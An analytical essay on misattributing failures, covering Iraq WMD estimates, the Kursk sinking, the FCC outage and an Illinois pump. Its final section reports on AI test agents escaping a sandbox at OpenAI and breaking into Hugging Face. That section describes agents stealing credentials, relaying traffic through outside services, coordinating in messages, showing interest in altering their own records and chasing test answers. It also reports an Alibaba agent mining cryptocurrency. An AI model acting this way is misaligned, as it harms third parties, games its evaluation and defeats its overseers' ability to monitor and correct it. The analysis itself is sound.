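Analysts saw more traffic at the depots partly because the United States was taking more pictures. Satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites more than doubled between 2001 and 2002, but the analysts did not know how much it had grown, so they attributed some of the additional sightings to increased activity.

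Layering also made analysts more confident about one type of weapon because of what they believed about another. A senior analyst of chemical weapons said he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq had little in the way of a chemical programme. Curveball's reports reversed that shift, because the analysts reasoned that a country secretly making biological weapons was probably making chemical ones too.

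### Who would have objected?

Analysts expected a war, and they told the commission that they had leaned towards the worst case because American troops would soon have to face whatever Iraq had. An analyst who missed a real weapon might also share the blame for soldiers' deaths, while one who raised a false alarm would have made the same mistake as nearly everyone else. Assuming the worst can be a sensible way to prepare an army, but the analysts did not explain in the estimate that they had done this, so readers could take the worst case as the analysts' actual prediction.

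Analysts at the CIA's weapons centre said their managers rewarded judgments that fitted the consensus and discouraged others. In late 2003, after visiting Iraq, one of them argued that Curveball had made up his story. His office director accused him of "making waves", and the centre later asked him to leave. Another analyst who pressed for a new assessment of Iraq's chemical weapons said the same happened to him. Both cases came too late to influence the estimate, although they suggest what earlier dissenters might have expected. But the centre was not unusually intolerant of dissent by the CIA's standards. In a 2004 survey, 17% of its analysts said some managers made it difficult to publish opposing views, compared with 23% across the agency's analytical directorate.

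### Heuer's remedy

The CIA had been publishing advice on such errors for years. Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects articles he wrote for the agency's analysts between 1978 and 1986. Its chapter on cause and effect includes the story of the Soviet and Chinese specialists who each excused the country they studied.

Heuer was concerned with analytic mindsets, the working assumptions analysts use to interpret incoming reports. In *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, the book's closing chapter, he warns that these assumptions may influence a conclusion more than the evidence does. He advises analysts to state their assumptions and ask whether different ones would lead to a different conclusion, rather than to get rid of them.

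His best-known remedy is the analysis of competing hypotheses, an eight-step procedure. The analyst lists all the reasonable explanations and all the important evidence in a matrix. She takes one piece of evidence at a time and asks how well it fits each explanation, to find out which evidence helps distinguish between them. She tries to disprove each explanation, and prefers the one with the least evidence against it. Finally, she checks how much her conclusion depends on a few pieces of evidence and notes what future events would change it.

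A small matrix for the tubes, using evidence available before the war, might look like this:

| Evidence | If for centrifuges | If for rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Strong 7075-T6 alloy | Fits | Fits |
| Same dimensions as the rocket tubes seen in 1996 | Coincidence or disguise | Fits |
| Anodized outer surface | Unhelpful | Fits |
| Very tight tolerances | Odd, since Iraq's earlier centrifuges used tighter ones | Odd, since rockets seldom need them |
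| Little secrecy about the purchase | Surprising | Fits |
| Iraq says they are for rockets | Fits, as a cover story | Fits |

The CIA's case depended mainly on two points, that the tubes could work in centrifuges and that Iraq was good at hiding things. Both would also be true if the tubes were for rockets, so neither helps much to decide between the explanations. The dimensions, the coating and the lack of secrecy are more useful evidence, and all favour rockets.

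But an analyst's mindset can also affect how she fills in the matrix. Someone convinced that Iraq had disguised a centrifuge order as a rocket order would write "fits" beside the dimensions in both columns. The Army's specialists would have added a row saying that the walls were too thick for a rocket, because they had not looked up Iraq's rocket. The matrix also encourages people to judge each row separately when the rows may be connected. If Iraq had copied a rocket order as a disguise, that decision would explain both the dimensions and the coating, so an analyst who treated them as two separate points against centrifuges would be double-counting.

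### Does the method work?

Researchers have found little evidence that the method Heuer describes in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* reduces bias, although he calls it a "proven process". *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned the method with colleagues who had not, on a task whose correct probabilities could be calculated. Those who used the method were slightly less accurate, and their probabilities were less consistent with one another.

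Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, looked at how fifty analysts, some of whom had to use the method, reached their answers. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) was mixed at best. Analysts who used it were also less likely to take account of how common each possibility was to begin with. Both papers draw on the same experiment, so they count as one test. In a separate 2019 study, Martha Whitesmith found that the method reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people saw the evidence.

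A fair test also needs participants who start out biased and who use the method correctly. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2020), participants judging a criminal case showed no bias towards guilt with or without the method, and those asked to use it did not apply it properly.

These experiments tested individuals on short tasks, whereas organizations argued over the tubes for a long time. If the CIA and the Army's specialists had shared a matrix, they might have had to write down the dimensions of Iraq's rocket, or notice that nobody had them. Heuer recommended the method for controversial questions on which analysts want to leave a record of their reasoning. That benefit is plausible, but the experiments did not measure it.

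### Did politicians cause the mistake?

Many critics blamed the Bush administration for pressing the agencies to find weapons. The Institute for Science and International Security (2003), which had publicized the dispute over the tubes, wrote that senior officials first spoke about them in September 2002 as if nobody disagreed. It said the officials did this largely because they needed support for a war, and that several government analysts felt under pressure not to speak publicly.

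The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any judgment, and every analyst it asked denied that it had. The analysts had reason to deny it, but the timing supports their account. The CIA concluded in the spring of 2001 that the tubes were for centrifuges, before the September 11 attacks and more than a year before the administration made its public case for war. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which answered to a different government, also thought Iraq could adapt the tubes for centrifuges, though it noted that no definitive intelligence linked them to a nuclear programme.

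Pressure better explains why doubts went unspoken. The remark that the Department of Energy "didn't want to come out before the war" describes people adjusting what they said to what others wanted, even if nobody had told them to. The commission accepted that some analysts sensed dissent would be unwelcome, but it thought they sincerely believed the consensus.

Jervis reviewed the official American and British investigations, including Lord Butler's, in *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006). Against the idea that bad intelligence caused the war, he argues that the administration had already decided on its policy and "would not be deflected by new information", as quoted by E-International Relations. Paul Pillar, a former CIA officer, goes further in blaming the leaders. According to *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (2012), he points out that the agencies thought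 Saddam was unlikely to use weapons of mass destruction against the United States, or give them to terrorists, unless the Americans invaded. So even the mistaken estimate did not make a strong case for invading. Jervis also suggests that presidents may not welcome doubts because they need clear answers to sell a policy to the public and to sleep at night, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence*.

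Better analysis would probably not have led the agencies to conclude that Iraq had no chemical or biological weapons. Iraq had made both, had lied about them and could not account for all of its old stocks, so a careful analyst could still have thought that it probably had some left, though she should have been much less certain than the agencies were. On the nuclear programme, however, the agencies had agreed in December 2000, three months before the tubes came to light, that Iraq did not appear to have taken major steps towards rebuilding it. If the CIA had sent for the Italian rocket's specifications, it would have had little reason to abandon that view.

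## Blaming attackers for internal failures: the Kursk, the FCC and an Illinois water pump

When something fails inside an organization, the first people to explain it are often its own managers and engineers, who may have to answer for the failure. After the Russian submarine Kursk sank in 2000 and the FCC's website failed in 2017, officials blamed outsiders for what investigators later traced to internal faults. A water pump failure in Illinois in 2011 was also blamed on a foreign attack, even though the people who reported the attack had almost nothing to hide.

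### The Kursk and the foreign submarine

The nuclear submarine Kursk sank in the Barents Sea on 12 August 2000, during a Russian naval exercise, and all 118 men on board died. Bellona (2000), a Norwegian environmental group, reported two explosions just over two minutes apart, the first equivalent to 100 kg of TNT and the second at least ten times as powerful. Most of the crew died at once, but 23 men reached a compartment at the rear and waited for rescue.

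Admiral Vyacheslav Popov, the Northern Fleet's commander, was directing the exercise from a cruiser that recorded the explosions. According to RFE/RL (2002), a broadcaster funded by the US government, he ignored the signals, steered the ship away and ordered a search only nine hours later. The authorities refused foreign help for a week while Russian mini-submarines repeatedly failed to attach to the escape hatch. Norwegian divers then opened it within hours, as Isachenkov recounts in *Russian admiral* (2021).

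On 19 August Ilya Klebanov, the deputy prime minister in charge of the government's inquiry, said the Kursk had collided with a large "external object" (Bellona). He and the head of the navy, Admiral Vladimir Kuroyedov, doubted there had been an accident inside the submarine, mainly because they considered one technically almost impossible. The Chinese Foreign Ministry had rejected the American account of the Belgrade bombing on similar grounds, but it was judging a foreign intelligence agency, whereas Klebanov and Kuroyedov could have inspected their own navy's torpedoes. They could also have looked up a similar torpedo accident on the British submarine Sidon in 1955.

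A collision was conceivable. Carnegie Endowment (2000) called it by far the least likely theory, but noted that NATO submarines and a spy ship were nearby and that there had been collisions before. However, Russian submersibles spent five days searching the seabed around the wreck and found no trace of a foreign submarine, Bellona reported. Science News' *Explosions, not a collision, sank the Kursk* described an analysis of shock waves from across northern Europe that pointed to explosions on board. A British monitoring station also detected no collision before the first explosion, according to Voice of America's *Russian Admiral Re-Floats Kursk Sub Conspiracy Amid NATO Tensions*. The instruments might have missed a gentle bump, but a gentle bump would probably not have sunk one of the largest submarines in the world.

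Senior officers had good reason to prefer the collision explanation. Jamestown Foundation's *KURSK DISASTER SEEN AS REASON FOR NAVAL DISMISSALS* (2001) observed that naval authorities badly wanted to avoid accusations of negligence, and named Kuroyedov and Mikhail Motsak, Popov's chief of staff, among those who had blamed a foreign submarine. In December 2001 President Vladimir Putin dismissed Popov, Motsak and 12 other senior officers (PONARS Eurasia's *The Russian Navy after the Kursk*). Georgiyev (2001), in a Moscow newspaper, listed the heads of combat training and the rescue services among them. The dismissals came more than a year after the first claims of a collision, but they show that the officers' careers were at risk.

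Blaming a foreign submarine could also help excuse the failed rescue. Officials had at first reported distress signals from the Kursk's crew, which would mean that men were still alive while rescuers were failing to reach them. Popov later said the signals came from a foreign submarine (MarineLink). Investigators eventually concluded that the survivors had died within eight hours, but JAMnews' 25th-anniversary article, *Kursk*, says the tapping went on for three days. Popov also publicly defended the search, saying nine days after the sinking that the navy had found the Kursk three and a half hours after it failed to make contact (Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Kursk Accident*). RFE/RL's summary of the official investigation gives 31 hours, though the two figures may be measured from different starting points.

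In February 2002 the prosecutor general, Vladimir Ustinov, ruled out a collision at a press conference he held with Kuroyedov, as Gudkov reported in *THE KURSK WAS DESTROYED BY ITS OWN TORPEDO* (2002). Ustinov's final report that summer blamed a torpedo that had leaked hydrogen peroxide fuel. Some of the torpedo's parts were years past their service life. The crew had never handled such torpedoes, and the officers who cleared them to do so had no authority to. Ustinov nevertheless concluded that no one was to blame for the explosion.

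Putin's government also had a motive to call the sinking an accident, because Putin was trying to move closer to the United States. Pavel Felgenhauer, a Russian military analyst, told RFE/RL that the government opposed accusations against the Americans partly for that reason. But foreign seismologists had no stake in Putin's diplomacy, and their evidence supported the same conclusion.

Popov never accepted it. In 2021 he told a Russian state news agency that a NATO submarine had been following the Kursk and hit it by mistake. He said he knew the submarine's name "with a 90% probability" but could not produce evidence. His claim would be hard to test now, because the salvage team cut off the torpedo section before raising the wreck, and its remains were later blown up as a danger to shipping. Voice of America also reports that Popov and other supporters of the theory complained that the United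 States would not let Russians inspect its submarines.

### Why an attacker makes a good excuse

The American political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians usually care more about avoiding blame than about claiming credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Christopher Hood, a British scholar of government, extended the argument to officials and organizations in his book *The Blame Game* (2011). For Hood, blame requires that people see a harm as avoidable and hold someone responsible for it. Blame avoidance means choosing an explanation for a failure because it shifts responsibility away from oneself.

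An outside culprit helps with both of Hood's conditions. If a torpedo leaked, someone in the Russian navy should have replaced it, and someone should have trained the crew. If a NATO submarine struck the Kursk, a foreign captain is responsible, and better Russian maintenance would not have prevented the disaster. The excuse works even if the captain made a mistake, as he did in Popov's version. A deliberate attack is an even better excuse, because a determined enemy can defeat precautions that would prevent an ordinary accident.

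A foreign suspect also finds it hard to clear itself. The US Navy would probably have refused to let Russian officers examine its submarines whether or not one had hit the Kursk, so its refusal was weak evidence of a collision. Yet anyone who already suspected the Americans could take the refusal as a sign of guilt. The accuser can keep much of the evidence secret on national security grounds, and people who doubt the accusation risk seeming to side with the enemy.

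An organization benefits from blaming an attacker even when the attack was real, so having a motive doesn't show that the accusation is false. It is a reason to look harder at the evidence, as investigators eventually did at the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

### A television programme and a government website

In 2017 the FCC, the American communications regulator, was planning to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. The public could comment on the plan through the FCC's website, and on Sunday 7 May the comedian John Oliver urged viewers of *Last Week Tonight* to do so. His segment began at about 11 pm, and by about 11:30 traffic had risen by more than 3,100%, preventing some people from reaching the comment system, according to Nextgov's *FCC IG Says the Alleged Net Neutrality DDoS Attack Never Happened*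 (2018).

The next day the FCC's chief information officer, David Bray, said the agency's analysis showed multiple distributed denial-of-service attacks (FCC 2017). These attacks use many computers to flood a website with requests until it stops working. A large television audience visiting a site at once can also overload it, so the overload alone was poor evidence of an attack.

To distinguish the two explanations, the FCC's internal watchdog, its inspector general, looked for signs of coordination, which might include identical requests or large waves of traffic. Investigators found none, and the FBI told them it had no intelligence of any, according to PC Gamer's *The DDoS attacks reported by the FCC last year didn't actually happen*. The inspector general's report, *Alleged Multiple Distributed Denial-Of-Service (DDoS) Attacks* (2018), attributed the failure to a sudden surge of visitors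 and flaws in the system's design.

The FCC chairman's chief of staff asked Bray at the time whether the cause might simply be a large number of people trying to comment, which was the correct explanation. Bray replied that he was "99.9% confident" of an attack (Next TV's *FCC Report Finds HBO's Oliver-Incented Deluge Crashed Agency's Electronic Comment System* (2018)). The agency's own expert on the comment system also disagreed with him, according to Benton Institute's *Report on Alleged Multiple Distributed Denial-Of-Service Attacks*. In June the chairman, Ajit Pai, told two senators that a "cyber-based attack" had disrupted the system. He enclosed answers, which he said Bray had prepared, describing automated programs that had targeted it (Gizmodo).

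An attack was less embarrassing for Bray's department than a comment system that could not handle a surge of public comments. The inspector general criticized staff for describing a criminal act "rather than apparent shortcomings in the system", as Education Week (2018) reported. Fortune (2018) noted that the site had failed before. The department also had not known beforehand that Oliver was going to cover net neutrality. Some FCC employees knew but did not warn the technical staff, who might otherwise have prepared for the surge.

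Pai had a different reason to favor the claim of an attack, since a surge of genuine visitors suggested that many people opposed his plan. Free Press' *FCC Inspector General Report Shows Chairman Pai's Office Misled the Public* (2018) accuses his office of misleading the public, but Free Press campaigned for the rules he was repealing. Pai replied that the investigation had found no evidence that his office knew the claim was false (FedScoop's *FCC's IG, Pai slam ex-CIO Bray for 'inaccurate information'*).

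Once Pai could no longer blame attackers, he blamed Bray, who had left the agency and who, Pai noted, had been hired by the previous administration. Pai also said he had inherited a culture in which technical staff hesitated to contradict Bray in front of managers (Pai, in *Chairman Pai Statement On Office Of Inspector General Report*). This may well be true, but it is also blame avoidance, with a former employee blamed instead of hackers.

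### How a holiday login became a Russian attack

In June 2011 someone at the Curran-Gardner water district, near Springfield, Illinois, phoned a contractor, Jim Mimlitz, and asked him to check some data on its control system. Mimlitz, whose company had helped set up the system, was on holiday with his family in Russia. Associated Press (2011) reported that he logged in from there without mentioning where he was.

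Five months later, one of the district's pumps failed. A computer repair contractor found the Russian internet address in the system's records and reported it to the US Environmental Protection Agency, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Sorry Vladimir, our bad*. The information then reached a state intelligence centre, one of many that help agencies share warnings about threats. The centre circulated a report that a hacker had broken into the system and damaged the pump. Someone leaked the report, and dozens of news stories followed.

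The repair contractor had found a genuine login from a Russian address, and the intelligence centre treated it as the cause of the pump's failure. Investigators assumed that Mimlitz could not have been in Russia, so someone must have stolen his password. According to Dark Reading's *DHS, FBI Dispute Illinois Water Hack*, the centre wrote that nobody yet knew how many usernames and passwords the hackers had obtained. This expressed doubt only about the size of the theft and assumed that one had occurred.

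Federal investigators said within a week of the report that they had found no evidence of a hack. The pump had burned out. "I could have straightened it up with just one phone call," Mimlitz told WIRED. His company helped to build the system, so he had an interest in denying that hackers had got into it, but the investigators reached the same conclusion.

Even without the phone call, the login was weak evidence of sabotage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hackers cause one pump failure in 10,000, and that investigators would find an unexplained Russian login in half of those cases but in only one in 200 ordinary failures. The login is then 100 times more likely if hackers broke the pump, but it raises the chance that they did from 0.01% to only about 1%, because nearly all pump failures have other causes. The five-month gap between the login and the failure should have lowered the estimate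 further.

Each organization that received the warning could assume that an earlier one had checked it, much as the Defense Intelligence Agency had passed on Curveball's claims about Iraq. Public statements then made the evidence look stronger than it was. On 18 November the district's general manager said on local television that a hack had damaged the pump. When the federal government denied that there had been a hack, Joe Weiss, a security specialist who wrote about the report on his blog, cited the manager's statement as confirmation. But the manager was probably relying on the same login and others' conclusions about it, so his statement added little independent evidence.

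Something similar happened in Vermont at the end of 2016, when an employee of the Burlington Electric Department set off a security alert by checking his email. The utility reported the alert to the federal authorities, someone apparently leaked the report, and The Washington Post announced that Russian hackers had penetrated the American power grid. According to Fortune (2017), they had not hacked the grid or the utility.

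Agencies cannot wait for proof before they warn one another, because some of these attacks are real. WIRED's *A Leaked Memo Ties Cyberattacks on Minnesota Water Utilities to Iran* (2026) reports that state officials and others familiar with a series of incidents thought Iranian state hackers had "likely" carried them out. A utility that learns of such an attack quickly can disconnect its equipment in time. Like the analysts who studied Iraq, officials may also expect more trouble for missing an attack than for raising a false alarm.

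But a warning can go out quickly and still distinguish observations from inferences. Readers would have known whom to ring if the Illinois centre had written that someone had used the contractor's login from a Russian address in June, that a pump had failed in November and that nobody had yet asked the contractor about it.

### Did they believe it?

A person who falsely blames an outsider may be lying, may sincerely believe the accusation partly because it is convenient (psychologists call this motivated belief), or may not have checked. The public statement can be the same in all three cases, so it helps to look at what the person said in private, whether they acted as if they believed the accusation, and whether they kept believing it when it no longer benefited them.

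Motivated belief seems the most likely explanation for Popov. He was still blaming a NATO submarine two decades after Putin dismissed him, when he had no post to protect. He still had a reputation to defend, which may have been reason enough to keep blaming NATO. But he had apologized in tears on national television soon after the sinking and offered to resign (Voice of America), so he was not denying all responsibility. Other officers may have been less sincere. According to Felgenhauer, the navy's leaders would have liked to keep promoting alternatives to the official finding, including a story that an American torpedo had sunk the Kursk. Anyone who promoted both the torpedo story and the collision story cared more about having a foreign culprit than about what had happened.

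The evidence on whether Bray believed the attack theory is mixed. He defended it to a colleague as well as in public, and in an email he blamed "trolls" (Federal Times (2018)), which suggests that he did. But the FCC did not classify the event as a cyber security incident or refer it to the government's computer emergency team, as federal policy required. This is odd if the agency thought criminals had attacked it, though carelessness would also explain it.

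Bray could have believed in the attack and still misled people about the evidence. He said that "our analysis" had revealed it, but investigators found no record of any such analysis. They referred the matter to federal prosecutors as possible false statements, and the prosecutors declined the case. That does not clear Bray, since prosecutors would have had to prove that he knew the statements were false. Bray says nobody asked him what he had seen (Gizmodo). If so, the inspector general's office also failed to ask him an obvious question. Most likely, Bray made a hasty judgment that suited his department and then did not check it.

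In Illinois, the failure to check is enough to explain the whole episode. The state intelligence centre did not run the pump and could not have expected blame for its breakdown. Its staff were biased towards suspecting an attack because looking for threats was their job, but this bias was not an attempt to avoid blame. The water district might have preferred to blame a Russian hacker, but pumps wear out everywhere and few people would have held a worn-out one against the district.

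This difference affects how false accusations can be prevented. A rule requiring someone to contact the owner of a suspicious login would have stopped the Illinois report. It would have done little about the Kursk, because Popov still disagreed with the government's conclusion after it had searched the seabed and raised most of the wreck.

### When an accident is the better excuse

Admitting an enemy's success can be more damaging than admitting an accident. The cruiser Moskva, flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, sank in April 2022, seven weeks into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine said it had hit the ship with two Neptune missiles, and American officials supported this account. Russia's defence ministry said a fire had set off ammunition on board, and later that the ship had sunk in a storm while under tow.

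An ammunition fire was embarrassing for the navy, but a missile strike would have been more so. It would have meant that a country with hardly any warships had sunk the flagship, and that the cruiser's air defences had failed. Acknowledging a strike would also have confirmed to Ukraine that its new missile worked, and put the Russian government under pressure to retaliate. In 2000, by contrast, Russia was at peace with NATO, and a collision would have made the Kursk the victim of another navy's recklessness rather than of Russia's own neglect.

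People often trust an explanation more when it embarrasses the person who gives it. This sensible rule supports the CIA's account of the Belgrade bombing, but it can mislead anyone who doesn't ask whether another explanation would have been worse for the speaker. Taken alone, the Russian ministry's account of the Moskva could look like an honest admission of carelessness.

A government can also admit an attack and still blame its own people. In August 2002, days before the findings on the Kursk appeared in a government newspaper, a Russian military helicopter crashed in Chechnya, killing more than a hundred people. The defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, said a missile had brought it down. According to RFE/RL, he did not go as far as blaming Chechen rebels, but accused Russian military personnel of negligence.

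## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: an AI test taken for a deliberate attack

The Russian admirals and the FCC blamed outsiders for failures inside their own organizations, but Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets, really was attacked from outside. In July 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out many steps towards a goal with little human direction, escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody at OpenAI had meant the agents to attack anyone, but Hugging Face assumed that hostile people were behind the attack.

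### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. It had turned off some of their safeguards to see what the models could do, and ran them in a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents got out of this environment on 8 July. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test, and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July using login details that users had left exposed online. There they took more login details and copied some private data. Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), starts on 9 July because it includes the agents' preparations on other companies' systems.

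On 16 July Hugging Face announced the intrusion and said it had told the police. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems, but staff saw no connection with Hugging Face. A day later they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. When they asked Hugging Face about the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion, which meant that the two companies had been investigating the same event.

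OpenAI (2026) admitted this publicly on 21 July and said its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which could be misread as saying that OpenAI caught the break-in itself. The alert came on 19 July, six days after the intrusion had ended, and OpenAI needed Hugging Face's help to connect the activity to the intrusion.

Much of this chronology relies on OpenAI's own account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. They were not asked to check when OpenAI found out. OpenAI's claim that it did not know about the break-in is embarrassing, but as with the Moskva, it would have been worse to have known and kept quiet.

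Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) provides better support. Its sources also said that OpenAI realized only after 16 July that its agent was responsible. The sources and Hugging Face's co-founder, Thomas Wolf, thought the companies first discussed the hack on or around 20 July, though they may not have counted a customer's enquiry. OpenAI said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not specify them.

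Some people at OpenAI had seen earlier signs of trouble. In late May an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June staff traced another alert to ExploitGym and let the test continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of a service that supplied software to the test computers. They shut it down and made repairs, and testing resumed two days later. OpenAI says the leaders who handled that incident did not understand the significance of the agents' messages. Someone who learned only that employees had seen these signs might conclude that OpenAI had known all along. Jervis's Hypothesis 9 describes this mistake of seeing another organization as more coordinated than it is.

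### The disclosure of 16 July

Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an AI agent system had carried out the whole intrusion. The company did not know whether the agents used "a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one". A hosted model runs on its owner's servers, and people jailbreak it by getting it to ignore its safety rules. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Hugging Face added that, either way, "the attacker was bound by no usage policy".

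Neither description was right, because the models belonged to OpenAI, which had relaxed their safeguards itself. Hugging Face was discussing the type of model, not listing suspects, but both descriptions imply an attacker who had obtained a model without working safeguards. The disclosure did not mention the possibility that a laboratory's test had gone wrong.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, made the same assumption in an interview with Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, which Fortune published on 20 July. He believed the company had "caught the attack before the initiating humans were put in the loop". Forlini wrote that, according to the company's analysis, no human seemed to have initiated or directed the attack. Delangue apparently thought no humans had appeared because his company had reacted so quickly. That was possible, but he would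 also have seen no humans if there were no human attackers.

Hugging Face took an accident for a deliberate attack but did not blame a particular enemy, and nobody else seems to have publicly accused a state before OpenAI's admission. The Hacker News' *World's Largest AI Model Repository Hugging Face Breached by Autonomous AI Agent* (2026) referred to a "threat actor". Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) and The Decoder's *Hugging Face says an AI agent hacked its infrastructure* referred to an attacker. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) mentioned state hackers, but only as people who were starting to develop similar tools.

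Its assumption was reasonable. Nearly all intrusions are the work of people, and some of those people were already using AI. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code model to attack about 30 organizations, according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*. An escaped test had much less precedent. *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, called this the first publicly known case of AI models escaping a test and hacking another company. But in April Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the internet, as ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* notes.

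There were also clues that the intrusion came from a test. Hugging Face said in its disclosure that the attacking software seemed to be built on a security research tool, although criminals can use such tools too. It later reported that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an investigator initially gives a 1% chance that the intrusion is an escaped test. Suppose also that half of all escaped tests would go after only this kind of data, but just one in 200 criminals or spies would. Learning that the intruder went after only this data then raises the chance of an escaped test from 1% to about 50%. An investigator who has never thought of an escaped test has in effect given it a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it.

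The mistake did little harm to Hugging Face's defence. Closing the security holes and replacing the stolen login details were the right steps whoever was responsible. But if the company had thought of an escaped test, it could have asked the few laboratories that run such tests to check their records. By 20 July it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence, although that could have meant OpenAI was another victim. Meanwhile, agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems, and on 19 July they gained full control of a group of its research computers. If the companies had compared their evidence when OpenAI wrote on 17 July, OpenAI might have prevented this.

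### Why AI failures look deliberate

AI agents pursue goals and may collect passwords along the way, so their failures can look much more like attacks than most mechanical faults do, such as a worn-out water pump burning out. In research on agency detection, people perceive an agent where there is none. Hugging Face's investigators were right that something was pursuing a goal, but they wrongly assumed that a hostile person had set it.

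People can also see more of a plan than there was. On 16 July Hugging Face said it had separated the real damage from "decoy activity", which suggests an intruder trying to distract its staff. According to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), the company's later timeline covered about 17,600 actions, most of which it said had failed. Some of the supposed decoys may have been failed attempts. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had only simulated the destructive commands it sent to cloud services. This is good evidence against sabotage but not against spying, since a spy would be careful too.

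The agents also worked through third parties, as criminals do to hide their location. They used four accounts on four outside services, one to relay their traffic and another to store data. They did so at least partly because the test environment gave them no direct internet access, and they needed other systems to pass on their requests. However, according to ChinaTalk, METR found that at least a fifth of the agents were interested in altering their own records to hide what they had done.

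An agent that takes a forbidden route to its goal can leave the same traces as a thief or a saboteur. Hugging Face found that login details had been stolen and data copied. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes a similar case at the Chinese company Alibaba. While a team was training an agent, a firewall reported that the training servers were probing the internal network and producing traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, a common sign that someone has hijacked a computer.

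The team first treated this as "a conventional security incident", meaning either badly configured network controls or a break-in from outside. But the alarms kept recurring at irregular intervals. The team compared their times with its training records and found that they coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had opened a connection to an outside computer and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency, though none of its tasks called for either. This is the team's own account. Unlike Hugging Face, the team considered an innocent explanation from the start. It also had both the firewall's alerts and the agent's records, while Hugging Face initially had only the evidence from the victim's side.

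A team that expected foreign rivals to sabotage its AI projects might have found the break-in theory harder to give up. It could have taken the irregular alarms as signs of an intruder trying to avoid notice. If governments came to expect such sabotage, ordinary faults in AI training would look more suspicious, and an innocent rival would struggle to prove it had done nothing. The expectation could still be reasonable if rivals were planning sabotage. Checking the training records before accusing anyone would then be even more important.

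After the Belgrade bombing, the American government knew that it had dropped the bombs, but the owner of an AI agent may not know that the agent has done anything. OpenAI did not know for about a week. If Hugging Face had accused OpenAI on 17 July, OpenAI could have sincerely denied responsibility and been wrong. The companies did not quarrel, so the case does not show how an accuser would respond to such a denial. But if a government denied an attack and then had to admit that one of its laboratories was responsible, it would probably look as though it had lied.

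The Hugging Face case only partly supports the common argument that AI accidents are hard to explain because nobody can simply read a model's reasons from the numbers inside it. By 21 July OpenAI could already say that the models seemed to be looking for answers to the test. It could also read the reasoning that the agents had written down as they worked. But OpenAI did not publish a fuller explanation until 26 August, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

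By then OpenAI had found that most agents already had the answers, and that many kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed the grading would also check how they had solved the tasks. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also thinks training had rewarded some kinds of cheating. Hugging Face could not have discovered all this alone, because only OpenAI had the full records. A hostile government might not believe such records, especially if it knew that some agents had been interested in altering them.

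Secrecy can make outsiders underestimate how often AI accidents happen. CNAS reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks companies are under more pressure to disclose incidents that harm others than incidents inside their own systems. The case offers some support for this, since the public learned of the earlier trouble at OpenAI only after the attack on Hugging Face. If Hugging Face's investigators had known about it, they would have had good reason to initially put the chance of an escaped test above 1%. But nobody knows how many similar incidents AI companies have not disclosed.

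### If the model had been Chinese

On 3 August the American security specialist Bruce Schneier asked readers of his blog, Schneier on Security, to imagine that the model had belonged to a Chinese company. "This would be an international crisis," he wrote.

He may well be right, although he gave no argument. American investigators would have known that Anthropic had accused Chinese state hackers of using AI in 2025, so they would have had reason to suspect a deliberate attack more strongly from the start, even though the technical evidence in Hugging Face's systems could have been exactly the same. And if the Chinese company had not known for a week what its agents had done, Chinese officials could not have given the American government a correct explanation in that time.

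ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, reviewed Chinese media coverage of the intrusion. Some outlets described it as another example of dangerous American AI getting out of control, and state-led social media channels promoted the hashtag "OpenAI lost control of its model". None of the Chinese commentators it quotes said anyone had ordered the attack. A newspaper published by China's science ministry wrote that no human had directly told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

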